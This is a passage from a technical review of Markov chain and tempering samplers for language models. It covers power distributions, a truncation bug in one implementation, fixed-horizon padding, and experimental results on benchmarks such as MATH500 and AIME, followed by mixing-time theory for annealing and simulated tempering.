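A bug in a sampler's code can also produce the wrong lengths. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a sampler called Parallel Power Tempering that runs several chains at once, describes such a bug in Karan and Du's implementation. When a text ends early, each rewrite can run only to the end of the current text. A 10-token text can become a 4-token text, after which no rewrite can have more than four tokens.

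The correct acceptance rule would reject the shortening, because the chain cannot propose the 10-token text again from the 4-token text. According to Theodoropoulos and colleagues, the program can accept it because it compares the two texts' scores only up to the end of the shorter one and does not check whether the chain can return.

Their example has two tokens, a and e, where e ends the text. Each has probability 1/2 whenever the text is unfinished, and texts have at most two tokens. The possible texts are e, with probability 1/2, and ae and aa, with probability 1/4 each. The text aa ends without an e because it has reached the limit. With α = 2, the power distribution gives 2/3 to e and 1/6 to each of the others.

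A correct chain always has room for two tokens. It chooses position 1 or 2 with equal probability and rewrites the text from there. Starting from ae, it chooses position 1 half of the time, writes e in half of those cases, and always accepts it, so it moves from two tokens to one with probability 1/4. Starting from e, it chooses position 1 half of the time and writes a two-token text in half of those cases. Each two-token text has a quarter of the probability of e under the target, but the model proposes it half as often as e, so the chain accepts it with probability 1/2. The chain therefore moves from one token to two with probability 1/8.

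At the start, the chance of holding a two-token text is 1, which is 2/3 above the correct value of 1/3. Each step multiplies this excess by 1 − 1/4 − 1/8 = 5/8. After the first step, ae and aa are equally likely, so for N ≥ 1 the total variation distance from the target is

(2/3)(5/8)^N

The faulty chain also goes from two tokens to one with probability 1/4. Once it reaches e, however, it has room for only one token, so it never returns to two. It switches at random between e and an unfinished a, which has zero probability under the target. In the long run, it spends half of its time on each, so its distance from the target tends to 1/2.

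| Steps | Error of the correct chain | Error of the faulty chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.260 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.102 | 0.289 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.342 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.462 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.500 |

The faulty chain's error falls for the first four steps and then rises. The chain would therefore appear to work in a short test, even though running it longer would make its samples worse.

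Theodoropoulos and colleagues also prove a general bound. Let b be the target probability of all texts longer than some length h. Suppose that each step cuts any such text to h tokens or fewer with probability at least δ, and that no step can lengthen a text. After N steps, the chain still holds a long text with probability at most (1 − δ)^N, so its distance from the target is at least

b − (1 − δ)^N

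With δ = 0.01, the chance that the chain still holds a long text is at most 67% after 40 steps and 13% after 200. How much this matters in practice therefore depends on how often a program shortens texts and how many revisions it makes. In the two-token example, the bound tends to 1/3, but the actual error is larger because the chain also spends time on the unfinished text.

Running several chains and swapping texts between them doesn't fix this problem. A swap can give a long text to a chain that has lost its own, but only by taking it from another chain. Swaps therefore leave the total number of long texts unchanged, and that total can still only fall.

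### The fixed-horizon repair

As a remedy, Theodoropoulos and colleagues propose storing every text with the same number of positions, T. A filler symbol occupies each position after the end marker. The model must write the filler there, so each filler has probability 1 and the probability of the text does not change. With T = 6, a text that ends at its third token is followed by three fillers. If the chain rewrites the text from the second token, the rewritten part may use all five remaining positions.

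The chain now picks its cut uniformly from all T positions, whatever the length of the current text. If the cut falls among the fillers, the model generates nothing and the text stays the same. Otherwise, the model rewrites everything from the cut onward until it produces an end marker or reaches position T. A text can therefore grow back as well as shrink, and the Metropolis–Hastings rule compares moves that are possible in both directions.

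The factor old length / new length disappears because each position is always chosen with probability 1/T. Its effect remains, because a step leaves the text unchanged when the cut falls among the fillers, and this happens more often with shorter texts. With T = 1,000, it happens in four out of five steps for a 200-token text and three out of five for a 400-token text. Choosing only among real tokens would avoid these idle steps but bring the factor back.

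*Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses empty tokens to pad texts of different lengths to the same length. Padding still requires choosing a maximum length, T, which is part of the definition of the target. A text that reaches T without an end marker, like aa in the example, counts as complete.

The repaired chain converges to its target, but possibly slowly. Theodoropoulos and colleagues derive a guaranteed rate of convergence from the occasional rewrites of the whole text, but point out that this rate doesn't ensure a small error within a practical number of steps.

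### Which length problems can tempering help with?

Tempering helps a chain move between lengths only if the chain already has the right moves and acceptance rule. It can help with the billion-step wait between 10 and 20 tokens, because at α = 1 and λ = 0 all lengths in that example are equally probable, and insertions and deletions can move freely between them. Flattening the target doesn't add length-changing moves to a chain that has none, or let texts grow back in a program that can only shorten them. If the target itself favours short texts, a tempered chain that samples it correctly will return short texts too, and getting longer ones requires changing the reward, λ or α.

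Starting one chain from a short text and another from a long one can expose slow movement or missing moves, but it may not expose the truncation fault, because the texts in both chains can shrink to the same wrong lengths. Comparing a chain's results with a target small enough to calculate exactly, like the one with two tokens, is a better check.

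## What has been observed when such chains run on real language models?

Nobody can calculate the target distribution of a real language model exactly, so experiments rely on indirect evidence. Some track how the text changes from step to step, and a few estimate the chain's distance from the target. Most only score the final answers, which can improve without the chain coming close to its target. The experiments below all use open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

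### Chains that stop moving as α rises

To measure how much a chain moves, Talwar and colleagues ran one for the power distribution for 400 steps at different values of α and plotted the log-probability of its current text. The plots became flatter as α rose, with the chain staying in one region of high probability. They also compared the chain's decisions with those of a greedy hill climber, which uses a version of the acceptance rule without the correction for the proposal. The decisions became more similar as α increased.

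A short calculation shows how this can happen. If the base model writes the new endings at ordinary temperature, the proposal correction cancels one of the α factors in the target ratio, and the chain accepts with probability

A = min{1, [p(y′)/p(y)]^(α − 1)}

Talwar and colleagues note that rewriting whole blocks changes the log-probability by tens of units. For a drop of 10 units, the acceptance probability A is about 0.7% at α = 1.5 and 1 in 11 trillion at α = 4. At both values, the chain accepts every rise and almost no large drops. If the model writes the endings at temperature 1/α, as in Karan and Du's sampler, the correction is no longer small and cancels all α factors. How closely the chain resembles hill climbing should therefore depend on the proposal temperature as well as on α.

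A chain that has correctly settled on a few very probable texts would also produce a flat plot, so a flat plot does not prove that a chain is trapped. Counting the accepted moves that raise the log-probability and those that lower it would give more information. In equilibrium the two counts are equal, because flows balance. An excess of upward moves would show that the chain is still climbing. Equal counts would be inconclusive, since a chain that has settled into a single mode also balances its moves.

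Talwar and colleagues conclude that power samplers improve answers by finding probable text, without reaching the power distribution. For the Markov chain, they infer this from how it moved, since they did not estimate its distance from that distribution. They have stronger evidence about *Power-SMC*, which grows many texts in parallel and copies those with large weights. The 64 texts started with equal weights, but within 64 tokens the weights were so uneven that the group was equivalent to only about eight independent texts. By the end, all 64 texts descended from six distinct beginnings.

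The log-probabilities of the Power-SMC samples also barely changed between α = 1.5 and α = 4. Under the true power distribution, the average log-probability rises with α at a rate equal to the variance of the log-probability, so it should have risen noticeably unless that variance was close to zero. This check can detect a sampler that ignores α, but not a trapped chain, because the same relation holds within a single mode.

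To test whether simple selection could produce the same gains, Talwar and colleagues generated 16 low-temperature solutions in parallel. After every 64 tokens, they kept the four most likely and copied them to bring the group back to 16. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for a single low-temperature solution. Picking the complete solution with the highest average log-probability per token scored 67.2%. The comparison did not include the Markov chain, so it supports the claim about the chain only by analogy. When Zhou and colleagues gave their entropy-cut chain and best-of-n the same token budget, the chain usually scored higher.

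### Training a model to match the target

Talwar and colleagues also asked whether the power distribution would give better answers if one could sample from it more accurately. They trained a copy of the model, q, to match it by minimising

L(q) = E_q[log q(y) − α log p(y)] = KL(q ‖ π) − log Z

where π is the power distribution and Z is the sum of p(y)^α over all texts. Their method, Power-RLOO, needs no outside reward. It starts from low-temperature sampling and trains a small set of added weights to account for how each token affects the probability of later ones. Training went through α = 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, with 200 updates at each value and 320 texts per update, or 256,000 texts in total.

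A falling L means that q is getting closer to π in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is more direct evidence about distance than the chain's movement is. But because Z is unknown, L does not show how much distance remains. The divergence also increases only slightly when q misses a mode. If π has two equally probable families of texts and q reproduces one perfectly but never produces the other, KL(q ‖ π) is only log 2, or about 0.69. A difference that small is easy to overlook when the log-probabilities of individual texts differ by tens of units.

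Whether the trained model beat the other methods depended on the model it started from. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, it scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 77.0% and 36.5% for the best of the other methods. With Phi-3.5-mini, it scored 43.6% on MATH500, behind Power-SMC at 46.6%, and 29.2% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as low-temperature sampling at 29.4%. This suggests that closeness to the power distribution is not enough to explain the gains, because the trained model should then have beaten the cruder samplers on Phi as well.

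With Qwen2.5-7B before instruction training, the trained model collapsed to very short, unusable answers. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the target itself, because short texts tend to have higher total probability, and argue that other samplers avoid the problem only because they fail to converge. The two-family example gives some reason for caution, because a model trained on this objective can settle on short answers with little penalty even if they hold only half of the target probability. Still, the collapse is the best evidence so far that the earlier toy model's strong preference for short text can also arise with a real model.

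Milder sharpening may be more useful. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at α = 1.5, a large set of attempts at a MATH500 problem was more likely to include a correct one than a set of the same size from the base model. This benefit shrank as α rose.

### Power sampling on competition problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Karan and Du's sampler on harder problems and longer answers, and measured only output quality. They set α = 4, divided each response into 16 blocks with ten revisions per block, and allowed up to 8,192 tokens. They ran the chain eight times on each problem and compared the results with eight ordinary samples and one greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at each step. The ordinary sampling was also somewhat sharpened, with a temperature of 0.6 and the least likely tokens removed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

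| Problems | Base model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.80 | 71.10 | 73.45 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B | 74.60 | 75.98 | 78.53 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.80 | 46.15 | 49.65 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 23.33 | 20.83 | 20.42 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 |
| AIME 2022–2024 | Qwen3-4B | 11.11 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

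The chain improved all three models' results on MATH500, mostly by making them more reliable on problems they could already solve. With Qwen3-4B, eight chain runs solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while eight ordinary samples solved 408. The chain runs solved only two problems that the ordinary samples missed, and missed ten that the ordinary samples solved.

On the harder AIME problems, the chain clearly beat ordinary sampling only on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-4B. It got 33 of 240 answers right across that year's 30 problems, compared with 23 for ordinary sampling, and greedy decoding did about as well as the chain. Differences of this size need care because repeated runs of the unmodified Qwen3-4B ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% on all 120 problems from 2022 to 2025.

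On AIME, the chain also damaged many responses. The share with no final answer rose from 12.2% under ordinary sampling to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

The power distribution may favour some of these loops, because once a model begins repeating itself, each next token is nearly certain. Suppose that a loop of 2,000 tokens has a probability of 0.99 per token, while a proper solution contains 40 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each and is otherwise certain. The loop's log-probability is about −20 and the solution's is about −28. At α = 4, the loop has some 18 trillion times the target probability of the solution, so a sampler that returned the loop would be working correctly. The truncation fault in Karan and Du's program could also leave answers unfinished, if Zhang and colleagues' version shares it.

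Another of their experiments shows how much early tokens matter. A version of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning usually begins its responses with "Alright" and has an accuracy of 19.32% on the 120 AIME problems. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with that word and then continue on its own, its accuracy rose from 10.00% to 13.23%.

A chain with uniform cuts seldom revisits the opening. If the 16 blocks have 512 tokens each, there is only about a 6% chance that any of the 160 revisions to a full-length response will start at the first token. But the experiment does not show that the power distribution favours "Alright", so a chain that revised its opening more often might not improve.

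Zhang and colleagues also tried a chain that revises only where a separate predictor expects the trained model to disagree strongly with the base model. It scored 9.84%, about the same as ordinary sampling at 10.00%. Given 16 attempts per problem, it solved 24.17% of problems at least once, compared with 30.00% for ordinary sampling. Choosing where to revise therefore did not improve the answers, at least with this predictor.

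### An external reward with a moderate coefficient

Faria and Smith's QAlign experiments used suffix resampling with a learned reward. They too measured output quality, but with more encouraging results.

The first experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, with λ set to 1. Faria and Smith trained the reward model on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, using the known answers to choose the pairs. They compared QAlign with other methods at 4,096 solutions per problem. QAlign's error rate kept falling as it used more computation on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, and GSM-Symbolic, which varies their names, numbers and wording. Its accuracy relative to that of a single ordinary answer was 35% higher on GSM8K and 98% higher on GSM-Symbolic. On GSM8K, best-of-n was ahead for a time, but its error rate later rose as it selected answers that the reward model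 scored too highly.

The second experiment paired Tülu3-8B-SFT with a general reward model from the same family and set λ = 2. Each method used 1,024 samples per prompt. QAlign took a majority vote over the final answers in its chain or, for open-ended instructions, chose the text most similar to the others.

| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
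| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 |

QAlign's average was also higher than the 65.6% scored by a majority vote over answers from a version of the model trained on human preferences. However, that trained model was slightly ahead on three of the five benchmarks.

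Comparing QAlign with the weighted vote gives an indirect check on convergence. The weighted vote draws independent texts from the base model and weights each by exp(λ r), so with unlimited samples both methods should choose the same answers. After 1,024 samples their IFEval scores differ by 26 points, so at least one method was still far from its limit. It was probably the weighted vote, since a few high-reward texts can receive most of the weight, but that would not show that the chain had converged. Rising accuracy doesn't show it either, because a vote over more samples becomes more reliable even if the chain explores only part of the target.

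The 50% acceptance rate that Faria and Smith aimed for implies a fairly mild tilt. For whole-text proposals and normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the average acceptance rate in equilibrium is

2Φ(−λσ/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A rate of 50% requires λσ to be about 0.95. The tilt then raises the average reward by 0.95σ, roughly as much as picking the best of three or four independent texts. Matching the average reward of the best of 1,000 would require λσ of about 3.2, and the chain would accept only about 2% of proposals. Suffix resampling keeps part of the old text, so its rewards change less from one step to the next and a 50% acceptance rate can go with a stronger tilt. Even so, QAlign's success says little about chains with a very large λ.

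Acceptance rates are weak evidence of mixing, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which uses chains guided by gradients, also checks the autocorrelation time, roughly the number of steps before a score stops depending on its earlier values. In the runs shown, this was 9 to 13 steps, compared with 900 steps per stage. A chain with a short autocorrelation time can still be trapped. For example, if algebraic and geometric proofs earn similar rewards, the reward can vary freely while the chain produces only algebraic proofs.

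For individual prompts, Faria and Smith consistently found two humps in the rewards of independent base-model responses. They suspect this happens because the reward model's training separates preferred from rejected answers. One rewrite may be enough to move the chain between the humps, so two humps do not by themselves mean two modes. The upper hump may also contain several approaches that the chain cannot easily switch between.

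### Chains under a grammar

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* is the only one of these papers to estimate a chain's distance from its target. Gonzalez and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write formulas and other structured text. The target was the model's own distribution restricted to valid texts. They ran each chain 100 times for between 1 and 10 steps on 36 problems. The chains began with text from a decoder that blocks invalid tokens, which guarantees a valid result but distorts the probabilities.

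They estimated the divergence by comparing the frequencies of the final texts with the model's probabilities for them. The estimate fell, with some random fluctuation, as the chains took more steps. They also prove that the true total variation distance never increases with more steps, but this holds for any chain whose stationary distribution is the target, including one that is trapped.

The estimate uses only texts that some run produced. Suppose half of the target probability belongs to family A and half to family B, and every run ends in A. If the texts from A have the right relative frequencies, the estimated divergence is zero apart from the constant, even though the total variation distance is 0.5. There is a further weakness when texts are long and the 100 final texts are all different. Each then has a frequency of 1/100, and up to a constant the estimate becomes

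−log 100 − average log p of the final texts

This number falls whenever the chains find likelier texts, whether or not they cover the target in the right proportions.

Gonzalez and colleagues also used the samples to test software. For each method, they gave 100 generated files to a program that alters them to find inputs that make the software run new parts of its code. After an hour of testing the SQLite database, tests that started with files from the constrained decoder had covered 28.26% of the code's branches. Tests that started with files from chains with uniform cuts covered 29.47% after two steps per chain, 31.41% after five and 32.93% after ten. The samples became more useful as the chains ran longer, but coverage was still rising at ten steps, the last measurement.

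The chains' ranking by coverage was the reverse of their ranking by estimated divergence. Chains that rewrote the whole text had the lowest estimated divergence but covered 32.36%, while chains that cut at uncertain positions covered 33.70%. These differences are small, but they suggest that sampling more accurately from the target does not necessarily produce the most useful set of texts.

### Trapped, concentrated or aimed at the wrong target?

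The flat plots at large α could come from a trapped chain or a concentrated target. Differences between runs help distinguish these explanations. If every run had reached a target concentrated on one answer, runs on the same problem would almost always agree.

Separate runs on the same prompt often disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' MATH500 experiment with Qwen3-4B, single runs of the chain were correct 73.45% of the time, but at least one of eight runs was correct on 80.0% of problems. So on at least 7% of the problems, some runs must have been right and others wrong. Either both kinds of answer have substantial probability under the target for those problems, or some runs had not converged to the target. Karan and Du also found that separate runs of their sampler stayed varied. Together with the flat plots, this variation points towards trapping, but the evidence comes from different models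 and prompts. Nobody in these studies checked whether one long chain visits the same range of answers as many separate chains on the same prompt.

The collapse to short answers and the repetitive endings could also mean that the power distribution is a poor target for some models, in which case a chain that mixed faster would reach bad answers sooner. This problem comes from using log-probability as the reward and need not affect other rewards. In a larger run, Zhang and colleagues estimated that 256 ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B include at least one correct answer for 61.64% of the AIME problems. On those problems, a reward for correct answers with a large λ would put most of the target probability on correct answers, although the chain would still have to find them.

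These explanations can also be true at the same time. On an easy problem, the power distribution may favour correct solutions so strongly that finding one is enough. On a harder problem, a chain may be stuck in one wrong approach while its target favours another. Talwar and colleagues' evidence counts against the claim that accurate sampling explains the gains in general. Convergence may still help in some cases, since their most accurate approximation gave the best results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

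None of these studies measures how mixing time changes with λ for an external reward on a large model. QAlign uses a single coefficient for each reward model and reports accuracy. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a reward-like score from the model's internal layers to the power distribution, but its convergence argument covers only the limit of infinitely many steps. The evidence for the rapid slowdown predicted at large λ therefore comes from theory, small examples and chains for other targets.

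### Starting from different texts

Starting some chains from algebraic proofs and others from geometric ones, for example, would test for trapping more directly. If every chain keeps its starting approach, the chains are trapped, as with families A and B. If the geometric chains all switch to algebra and none switch back, the target probably favours algebra. If both groups end up switching at similar rates and spend similar shares of their time on each approach, the chain is mixing between algebraic and geometric proofs.

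The test cannot detect a third approach that no chain starts from or finds. Starting texts drawn from the base model are especially likely to miss an approach that is rare under that model but common under the tilted target. If the approach has a base probability of 0.001, all 100 starting texts will miss it 90% of the time, and about 3,000 are needed for a 95% chance of including it. The chains could then agree perfectly and still miss half of the target's probability.

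Texts from other sources can fill some of these gaps. Zhang and colleagues generated text with a base model, but used its trained counterpart's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This method solved 19 AIME problems on which all 16 samples from the base model had failed. Its solutions could serve as starting texts for a chain that targets the base model tilted by a reward for correct answers. If a chain stays near such a solution while chains from ordinary starts never find a correct one, the ordinary starts have missed part of the target. The comparison would not show how much probability that part holds, because the chains never move between the two groups of texts.

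## Does lowering and raising the reward coefficient free a trapped chain?

A chain that almost never leaves one family of texts at λ = 20 may move freely at λ = 2, because it then accepts moves to texts with lower reward more readily. Annealing and simulated tempering both use this by running the chain on a series of target distributions with rising values of λ. The series is called a ladder, and each distribution in it is a rung. Annealing climbs the ladder once, while simulated tempering moves the chain up and down throughout the run.

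### Annealing

An annealed chain starts at λ = 0 and raises λ in small increments to its final value, making a number of steps at each value and continuing from its current text. Neighbouring values of λ give similar distributions, so each stage provides a reasonable starting text for the next, as growing a text in blocks does. But once λ becomes too high for the chain to change families, it stays in whichever family it has reached.

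Suppose a text consists of two yes-or-no decisions, the base model gives all four combinations the same probability, and each move changes one decision. Yes-yes earns a reward of 1, no-no earns 0.9, and the two mixed texts earn 0. Let the reward coefficient λ rise from 0 to 50 by one unit every 1,000 steps. At λ = 7 the chain still leaves no-no about once in 540 steps, but at λ = 12 it does so only about once in 49,000. The shares of yes-yes and no-no over many runs therefore stay close to the target's shares in that range, even as λ keeps rising. About 31% of runs end in no-no, although the target at λ = 50 gives it only 0.7%. Spending ten times as many steps at each value of λ reduces the figure only to 26%.

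Annealing is more likely to work when the target has only one important mode. Jonasson (2019), in *Rapid mixing in unimodal landscapes and efficient simulated annealing for multimodal distributions*, studied chains that move between neighbouring points of a grid with n steps along each side. The target is proportional to f(x)ⁿ, where f may have several peaks but only one highest peak. If f has several peaks, a chain run only at the final setting needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, while a suitable annealing schedule needs about n² steps. As n grows, nearly all the target probability gathers around the highest peak, so the annealed chain only has to end up there. The theorem does not cover a target that splits its probability between two equally good families.

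### Simulated tempering

Simulated tempering makes the rung part of the chain's state, which now consists of a text y and a rung number k. With K rungs, the joint target is

π(y, k) = (1/K) × p(y) exp(λ_k r(y)) / Z_k

where Z_k is the normalising constant at λ_k. Some steps change the text in the usual way at the current λ. Others keep the text and propose a neighbouring rung l, which the chain accepts with probability

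A = min{1, exp((λ_l − λ_k) r(y)) × Z_k / Z_l}

The base model's probability cancels because the text stays the same. Once the chain is in equilibrium, its texts on the top rung follow the target at the highest λ, so one keeps those texts and discards the rest.

The rule contains the normalising constants, which cancel in ordinary Metropolis–Hastings. If the program uses estimates of them, the texts on each rung still have the right distribution, but the time spent on rung k becomes proportional to Z_k divided by its estimate. An estimate that is too large by a factor of two only halves the time on that rung. Leaving the constants out can do far more harm, because Z often grows exponentially with λ, and the chain would then spend almost all its time on the top rung, where it is trapped.

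Ge, Lee and Risteski (2018), in *Beyond Log-concavity*, estimate the constants one rung at a time. For a language model, Z is exactly 1 at λ = 0. Each further constant follows from

Z_(k+1) / Z_k = average of exp((λ_(k+1) − λ_k) r(y)) over texts from rung k

The program runs the tempered chain on the existing rungs, uses the texts from the highest rung to estimate the next constant, and then adds the next rung.

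Whenever the chain is at λ = 0, the base model can write a new, independent text, so each visit there gives the chain a fresh start. The same is true of the power distribution at α = 1. In most other applications of tempering, even the flattest distribution has to be sampled with a Markov chain.

The rungs must be close enough for the chain to move between them. If rewards on two neighbouring rungs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average acceptance rate for a rung change is twice the probability that a standard normal variable is below −σ(λ_l − λ_k)/2. With σ = 0.1, the chain accepts 62% of changes between rungs 10 apart but less than 5% between rungs 40 apart. Six rungs spaced 10 apart would cover the range from λ = 0 to 50. Since the chain moves up and down at random, a round trip over six rungs takes 60 proposed rung changes on average, even if it accepts all of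 them.

### A success with two decisions

Suppose that both yes-yes and no-no now earn a reward of 1 in the two-decision text. Every move away from either of these good texts leads to a mixed one, which the chain accepts with probability exp(−10) at λ = 10. Leaving a good text therefore takes about 22,000 steps. Half of the departures lead straight back, so reaching the other good text takes about 44,000 steps.

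We now add one rung at λ = 0, where the chain accepts every change of text. The constant Z is 1 at λ = 0 and about 11,000 at λ = 10. From a good text at λ = 10, the chain accepts a move down with probability exp(−10) × 11,000, or about one half. At λ = 0, it always accepts a move back up with a good text, but accepts one with a mixed text only once in about 11,000 proposals. If half of the steps propose a new rung and half a new text, the chain takes about 32 steps on average to go from one good text at λ = 10 to the other.

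Tempering helps here because the chain can change only one decision at a time. If it could propose whole new texts from the base model, it would draw the other good text once in four steps on average and always accept it, even at λ = 10.

For the same reason, a ladder does not help whenever the reward is either 0 or 1 and every proposal is a whole new text. In the earlier example with two families of base probability 0.001 each, the base model writes a text from B once in 1,000 proposals on every rung, and a chain in A accepts it at any λ. Tempering only makes the chain spend part of its time on rungs whose samples are of no use.

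Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also warn against tilting towards a property that a text either has or lacks, because the distribution cannot then shift gradually. To find unsafe text, for example, they suggest tilting towards a count of words that often occur in such text. The chain can then increase its reward in steps, but this helps only if the count rises along the way to the unsafe texts.

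Lowering λ also does not remove fluency barriers, such as the factor of 10,000 in the capital-city example. To lower them, the ladder must also flatten the base model, for example with targets proportional to p(y)^a exp(λ r(y)) with a below 1. At a = 1/4, the factor of 10,000 falls to 10. But flattening also makes nonsense more probable. At a = 0 and λ = 0, all sequences of six words are equally likely, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10²⁸ of them. It is usually simpler to leave p unchanged and replace the whole text with a fresh sample from p at λ = 0, which avoids the intermediate sentences.

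### A failure with a rare, excellent family

Fresh texts are useful only if they sometimes belong to the missing family. Suppose that family A has base probability 0.01 and reward 0.8, family B has base probability 10⁻⁸ and reward 1, and all other texts have reward 0. The two families have equal target probability when

0.01 × exp(0.8λ) = 10⁻⁸ × exp(λ)

which gives λ = 5 log(10⁶), or about 69. The table shows how their shares change along the ladder.

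| λ | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.000001% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0007% |
| 20 | 99.99% | 0.005% |
| 40 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 86% | 14% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 10% | 90% |

If every proposal is a whole new text, the base model proposes a text from B once in 100 million tries, at every rung. A tempered run of 10,000 steps therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever holding a text from B. In almost every run, all the samples at λ = 80 belong to A or to ordinary text, although 90% should belong to B. Adding rungs doesn't help, because the lower rungs contain no texts from B to pass upwards. Annealing fails for the same reason.

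Suffix resampling could do better if it could reach B through a series of texts with steadily rising rewards, but this example has no such series. The run would also appear to be working, because the chain could change rungs easily and return often to λ = 0, and separate runs would agree.

A family can also be common at both ends of the ladder and almost absent in the middle. For example, if all the ordinary texts with reward 0 use geometry, as those in B do, while A uses algebra, then geometry has 99% of the probability under the base model (λ = 0), about 0.007% at λ = 20, and 90% at λ = 80. On the middle rungs, the chain has to replace nearly all the geometric proofs with algebraic ones. The variety of texts on the bottom rung would not reveal this problem.

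### When does tempering provably work?

Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, divide the states into modes and give four conditions that together guarantee rapid mixing:

1. On every rung, the chain mixes quickly within each mode.
2. On the flattest rung, it moves quickly between modes.
3. Within each mode, neighbouring rungs overlap enough for the chain to change rungs.
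4. No mode has a far smaller share of the probability on a flatter rung than on a sharper one.

Mixing is rapid in their sense if the relaxation time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. The conditions apply to any set of states, including texts. Fresh draws from the base model meet the second condition immediately, and a sufficiently dense ladder meets the third, though the number of rungs may have to grow with the problem. *Conditions for Rapid and Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* (Woodard, 2007) shows that for the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, tempering is slow with a fixed set of temperatures but fast when their number increases in proportion to the size of the system.

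The theorem describes how the time grows, but its bound for a particular problem can be far too high. For the two-decision example with rungs at λ = 0 and λ = 10, it guarantees a relaxation time of at most about 67 million steps. The tempered chain crosses in 32 steps, and even the chain without tempering needs about 44,000.

The failing example violates the fourth condition, because the share of B is about 90 million times smaller at λ = 0 than at λ = 80. The companion paper *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* (Woodard, Schmidler and Huber, 2009) proves that a violation of this kind can make tempering slow for any choice of rungs. A mode's persistence is its share on a flatter rung divided by its share in the final target, capped at 1. Tempering mixes slowly if the chain seldom enters or leaves the mode on the sharper rungs and the mode has low persistence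 on the flatter ones. Low persistence over a middle stretch of the ladder is enough if the chain cannot jump over that stretch.

For several chains that exchange texts, the theorem gives a relaxation time of at least 7.5 million steps in the failing example, however many rungs there are. Its bound for a single tempered chain is much weaker and gives no useful figure here, but the direct count of 100 million proposals applies to both. Woodard and colleagues stress that the usual diagnostics miss this fault. Practitioners often take a high acceptance rate for rung changes and fast mixing at the bottom as evidence that tempering works, but both can occur when a mode is missing.

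The fault arises whenever a target has a broad mode and a very narrow one with similar total probability. In text, the broad mode might contain a great many passable answers and the narrow one a few excellent answers. Lee and Santana-Gijzen (2026), in *Sampling from multimodal distributions with warm starts*, give an example with two bell-shaped modes in d dimensions. The modes have equal weight, but the variance of one is σ times that of the other. Raising the density to a power β below 1 multiplies the weight of the broad mode, relative to the narrow one, by

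σ^(d(1 − β)/2)

With σ = 2, d = 100 and β = 1/2, this is 2²⁵, or about 34 million. The same collapse occurs if the ladder leads from the target to a simple starting distribution, as it does in reward tilting when λ falls to zero.

Ge and colleagues prove that simulated tempering works when this difference in shape is absent. Their target is a mixture of single-peaked components in continuous space that have the same shape but different positions and weights. The shape's curvature has upper and lower limits, which rule out extra peaks and flat stretches. The chain makes small random moves guided by the gradient of the log-density, without being given the components' locations. The running time is polynomial in the dimension, the distances between components, the inverse of the smallest weight and the inverse of the permitted error. *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture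 Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) improves the dependence on the error, so that the time depends on the logarithm of the inverse error.

The target may differ from such a mixture by a limited factor, but the running time grows with that factor. Ge and colleagues also show that the assumption of equal shapes is hard to avoid. If the variances of two bell-shaped components differ by even a constant factor, no algorithm that only queries the target's density and gradient can give the same guarantee for approximate mixtures in polynomial time. So a better ladder alone would not solve the problem in general.

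Neither result on mixtures applies directly to text, because texts are discrete and the families have no common shape. The conditions of Woodard and colleagues do apply to text, but checking them requires knowing the modes and their shares on every rung.

### Combining runs at different values of λ

Dorman and colleagues combined samples from the lower rungs to estimate how often a language model writes very unusual text. They used TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, to generate 100-token continuations of a prompt about a rhinoceros. The reward was an automatic readability score based on word and sentence length in one experiment, and the text's log-probability in another. Positive and negative values of λ pushed the chains towards opposite ends of each scale.

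Dorman and colleagues ran several chains with suffix resampling and annealing, using ten values of λ in each direction and 40,000 steps at each value. They discarded the first tenth of the samples at every value. They compared the chains using the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which rises above 1 when the averages of different chains differ by more than the variation within each chain explains. They excluded all samples from any λ where the statistic was 1.1 or more.

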